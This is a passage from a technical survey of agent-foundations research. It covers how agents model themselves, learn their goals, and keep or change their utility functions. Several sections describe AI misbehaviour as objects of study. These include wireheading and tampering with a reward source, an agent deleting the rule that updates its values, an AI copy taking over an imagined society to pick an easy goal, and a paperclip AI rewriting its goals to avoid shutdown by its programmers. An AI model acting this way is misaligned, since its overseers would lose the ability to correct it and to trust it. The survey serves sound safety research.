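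Even correct foresight protects Gandhi only if he knows where the offers end, because he has to reason backward from the last one. Alexander suggests fixing a limit in advance. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Five is somewhat arbitrary, but a fixed limit lets him collect $5 million and remain close to his original self. After five pills, he is 95% his original self and would prefer a limit at 90%, but he stops because he still wants his possessions.

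The chess robot could adopt a similar rule by comparing each proposed version with its original utility function instead of its latest one. Small departures would then add up until they reached the limit. But a later version that has drifted slightly would prefer a looser limit, and would edit the rule if it could. Alexander's friend is therefore a better safeguard than the oath, because the friend's instructions don't change when Gandhi's values do.

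### Learning about oneself from experience

An agent should be able to learn about itself from repeated mistakes. O'Donoghue and Rabin accept that someone who keeps postponing a task may eventually see that her plans are worthless and simply do the task, but they suspect that people learn this slowly and don't apply it to new situations. Everitt and colleagues want future models to include a general ability to learn the effects of self-modifications. Two formal designs partly achieve this by having the agent learn to predict itself from its own record.

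Bill Hibbard described one in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*. The usual way to value an action is to plan ahead, assuming that the agent will choose the best action at each later step. Hibbard's agent instead looks back and calculates how well things went after each past step $i$. If the present step is $t$, this value is

$$\frac{u_i + \gamma u_{i+1} + \dots + \gamma^{t-i} u_t}{1 - \gamma^{t-i+1}}$$

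The division converts the value of a short stretch of experience into the value it would have if it went on forever. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, earning 0.6 per step for three steps gives a discounted total of 1.626. Dividing that by 0.271 gives 6, the value of earning 0.6 per step forever.

The agent adds these values to its record as if it had observed them. It then looks for the program that best explains the whole record, favoring short programs, and uses it to predict the value that would follow each possible next action. It takes the action with the highest predicted value. Because it never plans beyond the next action, it doesn't have to assume anything about what it will be like later. If its results improved after past upgrades, it can predict that another upgrade will help, and it can also learn from upgrades to other agents. Hibbard points to research that found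 an approximate relationship between how many moves ahead a chess program searches and its rating, which makes it possible to predict how strong an improved program will be before building it.

The method is reliable only as far as the future resembles the past. A record of small, successful patches is weak evidence of how a complete redesign would turn out. The method also overrates recent changes whose harm is slow to appear. Suppose a patch earns the robot a utility of 1 on the first step and nothing afterwards. After one step, the formula gives the patch a value of 10, the highest possible score. After ten steps the value has fallen to about 1.5, but by then the robot may have installed nine more patches like it.

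The agent would find it even harder to learn that a patch had corrupted its goals, because it scores its whole record by a single utility function. If the patch replaced that function, the successor would rescore the past by the new one, so the corruption might not look like a loss. Hibbard doesn't claim that his design is certain to be safe. He expects practical systems to rely on statistical learning, so he thinks assurances about their safety may have to be confidence levels instead of proofs.

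His paper also gives an example of a goal that an agent would have a reason to rewrite. Hibbard wants the agent to serve human values, which may change over time. If it always scores events by the values people hold at the time, it can raise its score by making people easier to please. The designers could prevent this by having it score everything by people's values on one fixed date and move that date forward periodically. But the agent would choose each action using only the values from the date currently set, so it would have a reason to delete the instruction that moves the date. Hibbard's solution is to score each action by the values people held just before it, and to give the action zero if it made people rate the same events more highly.

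Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), also learns to predict itself, but it considers many hypotheses at once. It is based on AIXI, which plans by searching through all possible sequences of future actions. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI as replacing that search with a prediction of its own behaviour. The agent assigns probabilities to the policies it might be running, then uses this forecast of itself to score each action and picks the highest. It updates the probabilities as it sees what it does, so its predictions of itself improve with each round of choices. Wyeth and colleagues think this arguably describes human planning too, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

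Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI eventually chooses as well as AIXI. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, this requires the agent's predictions of its own behaviour to converge on the truth, so its real policy must be among its hypotheses. Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to meet this condition.

The agent also has to try enough different actions to discover its mistakes. Suppose the robot could take an upgrade that gains it 10 wins if it then studies endgames and loses it 2 wins if it doesn't. It believes there is a 10% chance it would study, so it expects to lose 0.8 of a win and refuses. If the true chance is 90%, the upgrade would gain it 8.8 wins on average. But because the robot never takes the upgrade, it never finds out how it would behave afterwards.

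*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls some of the assumptions behind the original argument for Self-AIXI unjustified. It proposes that the agent choose among all its actions with equal probability a small fraction $\tau$ of the time, and otherwise take the action with the highest score. The paper proves, without those assumptions, that this version eventually comes within a small margin of the best possible performance.

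The proof doesn't make the method safe for choosing self-modifications. Self-AIXI has a model of itself, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that it doesn't treat itself as part of its environment, so it can't represent damage to its own code. Garrabrant's objection to random exploration, that some steps can't be reversed, applies here too. If the robot acts at random on 1% of steps and one of its 20 actions would irreversibly corrupt its utility function, it has a 63% chance of taking that action within 2,000 steps.

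## Agents uncertain of their own utility function

The agents described so far could misjudge a patch or mispredict their own later choices, but they could always work out how much they valued an outcome. Some agents can't, for example because their designers left the goal for them to learn or defined it by a calculation too long to finish. An agent may even choose by a utility function that its beliefs contain no information about. When an agent has to find out what its goal is, its actions can affect the answer, and a badly designed agent will steer towards a goal that is easy to achieve.

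### Learning what to value

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that starts with many candidate utility functions and learns from experience which one is correct. Let $e$ be its experience so far, $a$ an action and $h$ a complete history that might follow. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_h P(h \mid e, a) \sum_u P(u \mid h)\, u(h)$$

Here $P(u \mid h)$ is the probability that $u$ is the correct utility function, given the full history $h$. The inner sum is therefore the average utility that the candidate functions assign to $h$, weighted by these probabilities.

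*Value learners & wireheading* describes a drone that delivers a sandwich to its owner, who may be at home or at work. Suppose the drone assigns a 60% probability to the owner being at work, and delivery to the right place is worth 1. Flying straight to the office then has an expected value of 0.6. If looking up the owner's location first reduces the payoff by 0.1, doing so is worth 0.9. The drone therefore has a reason to find out which goal it should pursue, even with no separate reward for learning.

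The calculation depends on the drone's self-model, because a history includes the agent's later actions. The online post *value loading* notes that such an agent may have to make probabilistic guesses about its future behaviour just to score an action. A drone that wrongly expected to ignore the owner's location after looking it up would see no point in looking.

### Using an evaluator or predicting it

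Dewey proposed his agent as an alternative to reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learner may tamper with the source of its rewards, which researchers call wireheading. The chess robot could do this by altering the chess program. For the drone, the source might be a box that watches it and sends a reward for each sandwich delivered.

An *observation-utility* agent contains the same box but uses it to plan. It scores each imagined future with the box as it is now and chooses the one with the highest score. Like a realistic agent considering "always 1", it gives a low score to a future in which it has rewired the box and delivers no sandwiches.

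The function an agent uses to judge the future can also include uncertainty about the goal, as Dewey's formula does. Everitt and colleagues pointed out that a realistic agent will stop itself from learning if each lesson replaces that function. Dewey's agent avoids this difficulty because its formula stays the same as it learns. The formula already specifies how much weight each candidate utility function would have after any possible experience, and the agent learns only which of those weights apply.

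All this requires an evaluator that someone can write down. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) distinguishes an easy and a hard problem of wireheading. Observation-utility agents solve the easy one. The hard problem arises when the goal is something like satisfying a person. The designers then have to define how much the person likes a plan, and the agent can usually manipulate whatever measure they choose, for example by making the person easier to please.

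### A goal that is too hard to compute

In 2017 Demski pointed out that the easy problem can turn into the hard one even when the designers have specified the evaluator. An agent may know the exact definition of its utility function and still not know what value it assigns to a particular outcome, because the calculation is too long. The agent then has logical uncertainty about its own goal, meaning it is unsure what follows from facts it already has.

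His example is an AI whose goal is to do what an imaginary human society, deliberating under ideal conditions, would decide is best. The AI can't simulate such a society, so it reasons about what the society would probably decide. Suppose it concludes that the society would contain a copy of the AI, because the people there might realize they are a thought experiment meant to guide real-world decisions, and might simulate the real world, including the AI, to understand it better. Suppose also that the copy could break out of the simulation and take control of the society's decisions.

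The copy runs the same program as the AI, so if the AI decides to take control in that situation, the copy does too. The AI can therefore choose, in a sense, what the society would have decided, which gives it an incentive to pick a goal that is easy to achieve. Suppose, for example, that the AI is 99% confident the society would choose a difficult goal, which the AI can only achieve 30% of, and 1% confident it would choose an easy goal, which the AI can achieve completely. If the copy leaves the society alone, the AI does best to pursue the difficult goal, for an expected utility of $0.99 \times 0.3 = 0.297$. If the copy takes over and makes the society choose the easy goal, the AI's expected utility is 1.

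One could try to define the ideal society so that it never builds copies of the AI, but Demski would rather the AI's good behaviour didn't depend on assumptions about what people do. He suggests that the AI ignore any effect its actions have on its estimate of its utility function. The weights then stay at 99% and 1% whatever its copy does, so a takeover would leave the AI with the same 0.297.

This resembles causal decision theory, which scores an action only by what it brings about. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, scores an action by how good the world probably is, given that the agent takes that action. The AI's decision is evidence about what the ideal society would choose, but it can't cause an imaginary society to choose differently. Demski also draws on the philosophers Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein, who argued that causal decision theory gets the "direction of fit" right.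 An agent should change its beliefs to fit the world and change the world to fit its goals. An AI that takes over the ideal society is instead changing its goals to fit what it can easily do.

Demski suspects a deep connection between causal decision theory, indifference to changes in one's goals, and willingness to accept correction. He also calls this picture a little too clean and probably badly wrong somewhere, since several of these ideas are likely to differ on closer examination. For example, causal decision theory and indifference differ when the agent learns its goal by questioning a real person. Leading questions *cause* different answers, so an agent using causal decision theory would take that influence into account, while an indifferent agent would still ignore it.

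### Does training produce agents that seek reward?

Alex Turner, who wrote *Reward is not the optimization target*, objected in a comment that both problems of wireheading rest on a misunderstanding of reinforcement learning. He argued that a reward during training strengthens whatever thinking led to it, and that the trained agent need not aim at reward. He therefore thought Dewey was wrong to say that reinforcement learners in general have this problem. He also thought designers should get good values into the agent's own thinking, with no need for it to consult a separate model of human judgement, and was confident that skilful training on human feedback could do this.

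Demski agreed with the complaint about Dewey. The definition of a reinforcement learner doesn't imply that it tries to control its rewards, and he thought that explanation of wireheading was false. He worried that training can't discourage wireheading. An accurate model of where the rewards come from will predict them at least as well as any other model, so no feedback will count against an agent that has learned to care about the source of the rewards instead of what the designers intended.

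*Stable Pointers to Value II* gives an example of this. People label examples to teach a system what "building a bridge" means. One hypothesis that fits the labels is that the phrase means actually building a bridge. Another is that it means being in one of the situations that people labelled as bridge-building for this system. The second hypothesis always fits the examples at least as well as the first, and no further example can refute it, because nobody can label a situation as both a bridge and not a bridge. Demski suggests asking people about imaginary worlds in which nobody is labelling anything, where the two hypotheses give different answers. This would require the system to explain its hypotheses in terms people understand, which is itself a hard problem.

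Turner replied that timing could solve the problem. If an agent comes to value making diamonds before it knows anything about its training, later rewards may have very little left to change. Demski disagreed, with low confidence, because he thought the order in which a neural network receives its evidence makes little difference, though he allowed that this may be less true of reinforcement learning. Turner thought this argument would also rule out cases where order does matter. For example, an agent that cared about diamonds could learn about its training and switch off its own learning before the next update, after which nothing could make it care about reward.

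They didn't settle this, and it is partly an empirical question about how neural networks learn. Turner's objection is strong against the claim that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers. It is weaker against results about agents that choose by an explicit formula, since those results don't depend on how the agent acquired it.

### Agents that avoid or force the question

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, asked when an agent that learns its values will try to influence what it learns. In his example, an agent assigns a 50% chance of being correct to each of two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which function is correct before choosing.

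By Dewey's formula, asking is worth $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$, because the agent will do whatever turns out to be right. Not asking is worth $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$, because the agent will cause three deaths, which has a 50% chance of being right, so it asks. But Armstrong warns that it is easy to mistakenly weight the candidate utility functions by what the agent believes when it chooses, instead of by what it would have learned in each future. With both weights fixed at 50%, a future in which the agent hears "cake" and bakes one is worth only 0.5, and a future in which it hears "death" is worth 1.5. Asking is then worth 1 on average, less than the 1.5 for not asking, so the agent doesn't ask. Armstrong notes that Dewey's paper mixes the two ways of weighting when the agent can't observe which of several worlds it is in.

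Even with the correct weighting, the agent may try to control whether it is told the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the answer will be "cake", but its design keeps its probabilities at 50% until somebody tells it. Asking is now worth 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so it avoids the question. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would give up almost 1.5 units of utility to get somebody to say "cake".

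Armstrong's first condition rules this out. For every candidate $u$ and every action $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(u \mid a)\right] = P(u)$$

In words, no action may change the probability that the agent expects, on average, to give $u$ later. The agent can still learn a lot, since an answer may move the probability of "cake" from 50% to 0 or 100%, provided that the agent considers both results equally likely. He calls this rule "conservation of expected ethics", after a similar rule for beliefs, under which someone who is sure that tomorrow's evidence will convince them should be convinced today. An agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must already give "cake" a probability of 100%, so it bakes one cake whether it asks or not.

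The condition isn't strong enough if an answer can mix facts and values. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is the easy one before it acts. Without further advice it makes three of the easy one, for an expected utility of 1.5. Now suppose that if it asks for advice, it will hear that the right option is the hard one. It would then make one of those, for a utility of 1, so it prefers not to ask. Yet the first condition holds, because cakes and deaths are equally likely to be the hard option and the probability of each stays at 50% on average. The stronger condition is that for every fact $h$ as well,

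$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(u \mid h, a)\right] = P(u \mid h)$$

If asking would make the agent certain that cakes are wrong whenever they are easy, it must already believe that cakes are wrong if they are easy. It would then choose the hard option even without asking, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question.

An agent that meets this condition and uses the correct weighting has no reason to avoid learning its values, and no reason to seek them out except to make better decisions. Armstrong doesn't know how to build such an agent in general, and he suspects that the condition may have to cover fewer facts to be useful.

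### When learning means discovering a fact

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues developed these conditions further in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). They describe a child who chooses a career by asking one parent and accepting whatever that parent says. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function, and becoming a doctor earns 1 under the doctor's.

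If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it asks the mother and gets 10. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning *riggable*, because the child can push the result in the direction it prefers. They show that an agent may even rig the result through an action that is worse under every reward function it is considering. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 2, whichever career follows. Asking her still yields 8 and asking the father yields 1, so the child asks her, even though asking the father would be better under either reward function alone.

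Now suppose the parents always agree, but the child doesn't know what they agree on. Asking either of them reveals a fact that was settled beforehand. This kind of learning is *uninfluenceable*, and it works just like learning anything else about the world.

If the parents answer independently, each with a 50% chance of saying "banker", the child can't rig the result on average by choosing which parent to ask. But it still isn't learning a fact about the world. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child would become certain of a different career depending on whom it asked, and no single fact could justify both conclusions.

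A chess example shows why this can be a problem. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal but can't choose its side. The chance that it will end up wanting white to win is 50% whether or not it reverses the goal, so it can't rig the result. It reverses the goal anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. This would fail Armstrong's stronger condition, because if the coin assigns the agent white, the reversal changes the probability that it wants white to win from 1 to 0.

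Armstrong and colleagues prove that an uninfluenceable learning process is never riggable. The converse holds on average if the set of possible environments is large enough.

### Indifference to the change

Armstrong's 2015 paper also has a rougher design that needs no probabilities over utility functions. The agent follows a function $u$ until a signal tells it to switch to another function $v$. The signal passes through a random device that almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it for good. After the switch, the agent's utility is

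$$v - \mathbb{E}(v \mid \text{switch}) + \mathbb{E}(u \mid \text{no switch})$$

Suppose the chess robot would win 100 games if the signal were blocked, and would give 40 lessons if it switched to teaching. After the switch it expects $40 - 40 + 100 = 100$, the same as without the switch. It therefore gains nothing by blocking the signal or making it arrive sooner.

The drawback is that before the switch, the robot plans as if it will never happen. Suppose the robot knows that it will switch to teaching tomorrow, and it can win either five games today or six next week. Armstrong proves that it will wait for the six games, and so never play them. Its beliefs about its future are correct, but its formula doesn't use them. For the same reason, it will sacrifice any number of future lessons to win slightly more now. Armstrong also mentions a concern, from a corrigibility paper he wrote with Soares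 and others, that the agent may neglect the switching mechanism or build helpers without one.

### Acting on a goal that one's beliefs can't reach

An agent might have a definite utility function and choose correctly by it without knowing what it is. Demski constructed such a case in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017) to repair an old argument against evidential decision theory.

In the original argument, a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is evidence that the smoker has the lesion, so evidential decision theory seems to advise against it even though abstaining prevents nothing. The philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells developed a reply known as the tickle defence. In its simplest form, it says that a person feels the urge to smoke before deciding. The urge is already evidence of the lesion, so smoking adds no further evidence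 and she may as well smoke.

Demski's robots have no "tickle", meaning that they can't sense what they want before they act. Each robot has one module that holds its beliefs and another that combines those beliefs with its utility function to choose an action. The first module has no access to the utility function or to the workings of the second, so the robot can learn what it values only from what it does. Demski admits this is a bad design, but thinks it is a fair model of one kind of human ignorance.

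Half the robots love smoking and value it at 10. The others don't care for it and value it at −1 because of the expense. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers and destroys all of them, whether or not they smoke. Every robot values being destroyed at −100.

| Robot and action | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
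| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

Under causal decision theory, the smoke-lovers smoke, because smoking adds 10 and has no effect on the hunter. Under evidential decision theory, their choice depends on how often smoke-lovers smoke. Suppose every robot tries smoking at random 1% of the time. If smoke-lovers smoked no more often than that, smoking would be no evidence that the hunter was coming, so they would smoke. If they all smoked, smoking would be nearly certain proof that the hunter was coming, so they would abstain.

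A reader of the post worked out the balance between these. The smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often as the other robots, so a robot that smokes has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover. A smoke-lover therefore values smoking at $10 - 60 = -50$. It values abstaining at about the same, because a robot that abstains has about a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover. The hunter destroys the smoke-lovers anyway, so almost all of them have given up smoking without gaining anything. Deciding on a policy in advance doesn't help, because the robots never knew less than they do now.

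Another reader argued that the fault lies in the calculation, not in evidential decision theory. Only robots that don't love smoking escape the hunter, so when a smoke-lover considers the case where it smokes and survives, it is supposing that it doesn't love smoking. Yet it still scores the smoking at 10, the value for a robot that loves smoking. It multiplies a probability from a module that lacks information about its utility function by a score from a module that has that information.

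A consistent calculation would score each case by the utility function the robot would have in that case. Both kinds of robot would then make the same calculation and act the same way, so smoking would not be evidence of which kind a robot is. With the payoffs above, smoking would be worth $0.5 \times (-90) + 0.5 \times (-1) = -45.5$ and abstaining −50, so every robot would smoke. This removes the paradox, but the robots that don't like smoking lose 1 unit of utility by doing something they don't want to do, because the calculation doesn't depend on which utility function the robot actually has.

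The same reader gave a case in which causal decision theory seems to do badly. Smoking is now worth 10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter will destroy and −90 to one that will survive, and abstaining is worth 0. Robots of the other kind never want to smoke. A causal smoke-lover thinks it has a 50% chance of being destroyed, so it values smoking at −40 and abstains. An evidential smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers smoke, so it will certainly be destroyed if it smokes. It therefore correctly expects 10 from smoking.

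A reply defended the causal answer with a story about a magic sword that helps good people and torments evil ones. Someone who has no idea whether they are good should leave it alone. They might feel a warm glow at the thought of wielding it and conclude that they are good, but the robots have no such feeling, or "tickle", to tell them what they value. The disagreement seems to be about whether a good choice is one that fits the agent's beliefs or one that fits what it actually values. These two standards don't conflict in this way for an agent that knows its own utility function.

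Demski wanted a rule that would let the smoke-lover smoke in both cases. He tried comparing each action with its alternative while holding fixed what the action reveals about the robot. In the reader's case, smoking then beats abstaining by 10. But if abstaining leaves the robot 50% sure that it is a smoke-lover, the rule still favours abstaining, by $0.5 \times (-10) + 0.5 \times 90 = 40$. Demski agreed that the rule didn't achieve what he had hoped.

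Another commenter suggested that each robot could rewrite itself, installing a successor that follows causal decision theory and has access to the robot's true utility function. But a robot that dislikes smoking doesn't know that it does, so it fears that such a successor might smoke, and would rather write a dislike of smoking into it explicitly. That choice would be evidence about the robot's own utility function, so a smoke-lover would have a reason not to write its real preference into a successor, just as it has a reason not to smoke. The commenter conceded the point and added that such an agent doesn't trust its future self unless it commits permanently to a policy.

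## Goals that refer to the agent itself

Demski's robots couldn't observe their own utility functions, but those functions gave every outcome a definite score. Other functions don't, because their definitions are circular or because they refer to a "me" that is missing from the agent's later model of the world. Even a clearly defined function can be hard to keep, because other agents can see it and treat its owner accordingly.

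### Utility defined in terms of utility

Suppose a servant's only goal is to maximize his master's utility. If the master gets 5 utility from tea and 2 from coffee, the servant assigns them the same values. He needs an accurate model of his master but hardly any model of himself.

The servant's goal is ambiguous, though. Suppose he finds a spell that would make his master adore cold tea. He shouldn't use it if his goal refers to the utility function his master has now, but he should if it refers to whatever function his master has at the time. A servant who knows only that he wants "my master's utility" to be high doesn't know which of these goals he has.

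Now suppose the master is equally devoted to the servant. Tea is then worth to each man whatever it is worth to the other. Any number satisfies both definitions, so neither man has a reason to choose tea over coffee.

Agents who care about each other usually care about something else too. Suppose two robots, Red and Blue, each value their own gain $g$ plus $k$ times the other's utility:

$$u_R = g_R + k u_B, \qquad u_B = g_B + k u_R$$

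Substituting the formula for Blue into the formula for Red gives $u_R = g_R + k g_B + k^2 u_R$, so

$$u_R = \frac{g_R + k g_B}{1 - k^2}$$

as long as $k$ isn't 1 or −1. With gains of 6 for Red and 3 for Blue and a $k$ of 0.5, Red's utility is 10 and Blue's is 8.

The robots can also find their totals by repeated substitution. Each starts with its own gain, then keeps recalculating its total from the other's latest total. Red's total goes 6, 7.5, 9, 9.375, 9.75, approaching 10. Every two rounds multiply the remaining error by $k^2$, which is 0.25 here, so the totals converge whenever the magnitude of $k$ is below 1.

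If $k$ is 1, adding the two equations shows that the gains must sum to zero, so gains of 6 and 3 have no solution. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) repeats an example by the economist David Pearce in which each of two people has a utility of 1 plus the other's, so each would have to be better off than the other. Gains of 3 and −3 have infinitely many solutions, because any pair of utilities works if Red's is 3 higher. If $k$ is −1, there is no solution when the gains differ and there are infinitely many when they are equal.

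When $k$ is 2, the equations have a single solution. With the same gains of 6 and 3, Red's utility is −4 and Blue's is −5, and increasing either robot's gain lowers both utilities. Ray and Vohra call a solution like this absurd. A robot that solved the equations would try to avoid gains, while a robot that started from the same definition but substituted for a hundred rounds and then stopped would try to increase them.

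### Errors that shrink and errors that grow

The robots needn't care about each other equally. Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, give one person a weight $a$ on the other's utility and the other a weight $b$ in return. In the robots' case, Red's utility becomes

$$u_R = \frac{g_R + a g_B}{1 - ab}$$

and repeated substitution converges if the magnitude of $ab$ is below 1. Red can therefore be extremely devoted to Blue if Blue is nearly indifferent to Red.

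If $ab$ is below −1, the only solution looks reasonable but is unstable. Suppose Red puts a weight of 2 on Blue's utility and Blue puts a weight of −1 on Red's. With gains of 6 for Red and 3 for Blue, Red's utility is 4 and Blue's is −1, and a larger gain for Red would make Red better off, as it should. But if Red overestimates Blue's utility by 1, it overestimates its own by 2. Blue, using Red's figure, then underestimates its own utility by 2, and Red's revised estimate of its own utility is 4 too low. Heifetz and colleagues think it plausible to require convergence, because otherwise the definition isn't robust to slight misperceptions. For an agent with an imperfect self-model, this condition determines whether thinking again about its own utility reduces its mistakes or magnifies them.

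In larger groups, small weights can add up. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, used the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices to study when people who care about each other's utilities have well-defined preferences over who gets what. Roughly, the group is well behaved if, after a suitable rescaling of the utilities, each member's weights on the others add up to less than 1. If ten robots each put a weight of 0.2 on each of the other nine, each robot's weights add up to 1.8. If each robot then gains 1, each one's utility is −1.25.

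When the loop converges, Red could replace its circular function with "my gain plus half of Blue's gain" and make the same choices, as long as it can't influence how much Blue cares about it. In that case, dividing by $1 - ab$ doesn't change how Red ranks outcomes. But if Red's weight is 0.5 and Blue's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9, Red's utility under the circular function rises from 10 to 13.6, although neither robot's own gain has changed. Unlike the simplified function, the circular one therefore gives Red a reason to make Blue care more about it.

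The loop can also contain a single agent. If a robot values its own gain plus $k$ times its own utility, then $u = g + ku$. When $k$ is 0.5, $u = 2g$, which is the same goal on a different scale. When $k$ is 1, the equation has no solution unless the gain is zero. Removing the gain from the definition leaves $u = u$, which every function satisfies, whether it counts wins, counts losses or always returns 1. A robot with only this definition doesn't have a goal yet, and a perfect self-model wouldn't supply one, because the robot would read its code and find the same definition there. An agent whose utility function takes too long to compute has a different problem, because its function does define an answer.

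### Carrying a goal into a new model

An agent may also define its goal in terms of a model that it later replaces. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that believes in classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so the agent can't apply its utility function. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because the agent's ontology, the set of states and objects its model includes, has changed.

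His procedure applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent perceives something that depends on that state. To carry its goal over, the agent looks for a map $\phi$ that translates each state $s$ of the new model into a mixture of states $s'$ of the old one. The utility of the new state is the average utility of that mixture:

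$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

A good map lets the agent use either model in place of the other. The agent tests a map as follows:

1. It translates a state of the new model into the old model.
2. It uses the old model to predict the result of an action.
3. It translates the prediction back, using a second map that runs in the opposite direction.
4. It compares this with what the new model predicts directly.

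The agent also runs the test in the other direction and compares what the two models predict it will perceive. It scores each mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. It then chooses the pair of maps with the smallest total divergence.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes its corridor has four places. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. The best maps he found match each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle place becomes a roughly even mixture of the old second and third places. The right end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and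 everywhere else has a utility of 0, as most people would expect.

This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached the right-hand end. If it had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same map would give that place a utility of 1 and the new middle place about 0.5, a compromise that the original goal neither required nor ruled out.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it takes too much computing for large models. He searched for the maps by starting from random ones and improving them in small steps. Different runs led to several different results, and he kept the best of ten. An agent that settled on one of the others might have ended up with a different goal. He suggests that before turning the agent on, programmers could define the utility function on a model they understand and translate it into every model the agent might adopt. The agent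 would then never have to judge a translation by a function that doesn't yet apply to its new model.

### When the model of "me" changes

One can apply de Blanc's procedure to an agent's concept of itself, though de Blanc doesn't. Suppose the chess robot's model contains one "me", and its utility is 1 if "I" win today's game and 0 otherwise. The robot then learns that its program is running on two machines, each playing its own game, and that it can't tell which machine it is on. If one machine wins and the other loses, the new model gives the robot a 50% chance of seeing a win. The closest match in the old model is an even mixture of winning and losing. The outcome is therefore worth 0.5, and the robot's goal is now to maximize the average result of its copies.

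The copies' total result would have been an equally natural goal. With two copies, the average and the total rank all outcomes the same way, but they can rank them differently if the robot can change the number of copies. Suppose it can run either one copy that wins 60% of its games or ten slower copies that each win 50%. The single copy has the higher average (0.6 against 0.5), but the ten copies have the higher total (5 against 0.6). De Blanc's procedure can never produce the total, because an average of old utilities can't exceed the highest old utility, which was 1. The procedure therefore rules out a goal that was compatible with the robot's original one.

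The robot's difficulty arose because it learned something true about itself. Its goal was clear only in terms of its old self-model, which was wrong. The procedure gives an answer even when the new model contains nothing much like "me". The total mismatch would then be large, which could serve as a warning, but de Blanc doesn't suggest a threshold. He also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, but an agent that rebuilds itself may well replace them.

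### Goals about one's own goals

The theorem that a perfect optimizer's successors keep pursuing its original goals assumes modification-independence, which means that the agent's utility doesn't depend directly on which utility function it has. A goal about one's own goals violates this assumption. Suppose the robot gives 1 point to each game it wins and 50 points a year to being an agent that cares about beginners. It now wins 100 games a year, and it would win 70 if it cared about beginners. By its present function, changing is worth 120 points a year (70 + 50) and staying the same is worth 100, so it makes the change.

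An agent whose goals refer to itself may never settle on one utility function. Suppose a robot has only two functions available, and each gives it a point for every day on which it has the other one. The robot will switch every day, and each switch is correct according to the function it has at the time. Neither function is self-consistent, even if the robot knows everything about itself.

### When others respond to the agent's goal

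An agent that cares only about the outside world may have to deal with others who care what its goals are. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical AI that wants only to make paperclips. Its programmers fear it and might turn it off. It considers promising to look after them, but it foresees that it would break the promise once it was safe, and that they would probably realize this. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. The change is right by its original goal because it expects to end up with more paperclips.

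They also describe a simpler game, to which I add numbers. Alice can be nice or mean to the agent, which has promised to reward her if she is nice. The agent gains 10 if she is nice and loses 3 if it gives her the reward. Once she has been nice, the agent has no reason to keep its promise. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the agent gets nothing. If the agent visibly changed its utility function so that it hated breaking promises, Alice would be nice, and the agent would get 7 by its original function.

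Miller and colleagues argue that the best behaviour by an agent's old utility function may include changing that function. They are replying to the objection that an agent could apparently keep its old function and still behave in whatever way the new one would produce. They imagine a villain who will destroy everything the agent values unless its utility function changes. The agent can't satisfy him by acting as if it had changed, because he has a brain scanner.

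Modification-independence fails here because of the environment. Alice treats two agents differently even if they have made the same moves, because she has read their utility functions. An agent with a perfect self-model can therefore discover that its present utility function isn't self-consistent, but it also needs an accurate model of how others will read it, which it can't get by inspecting its own code.

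Miller and colleagues expect an agent to change its utility function for this reason only if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe the function. An agent far more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to do it. A taste for honesty helped in the example with Alice, but being readable can also be a disadvantage. In another of their examples, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If everyone knows that the agent can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so silence reveals weakness and the attacker destroys the castle. If everyone knows that the agent can lie, the attacker can't tell whether the castle is strong and only raids the fields. If the agent loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 2 when the fields are raided, an honest agent loses 5 on average and a liar loses 2.

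### Functions that depend on other functions

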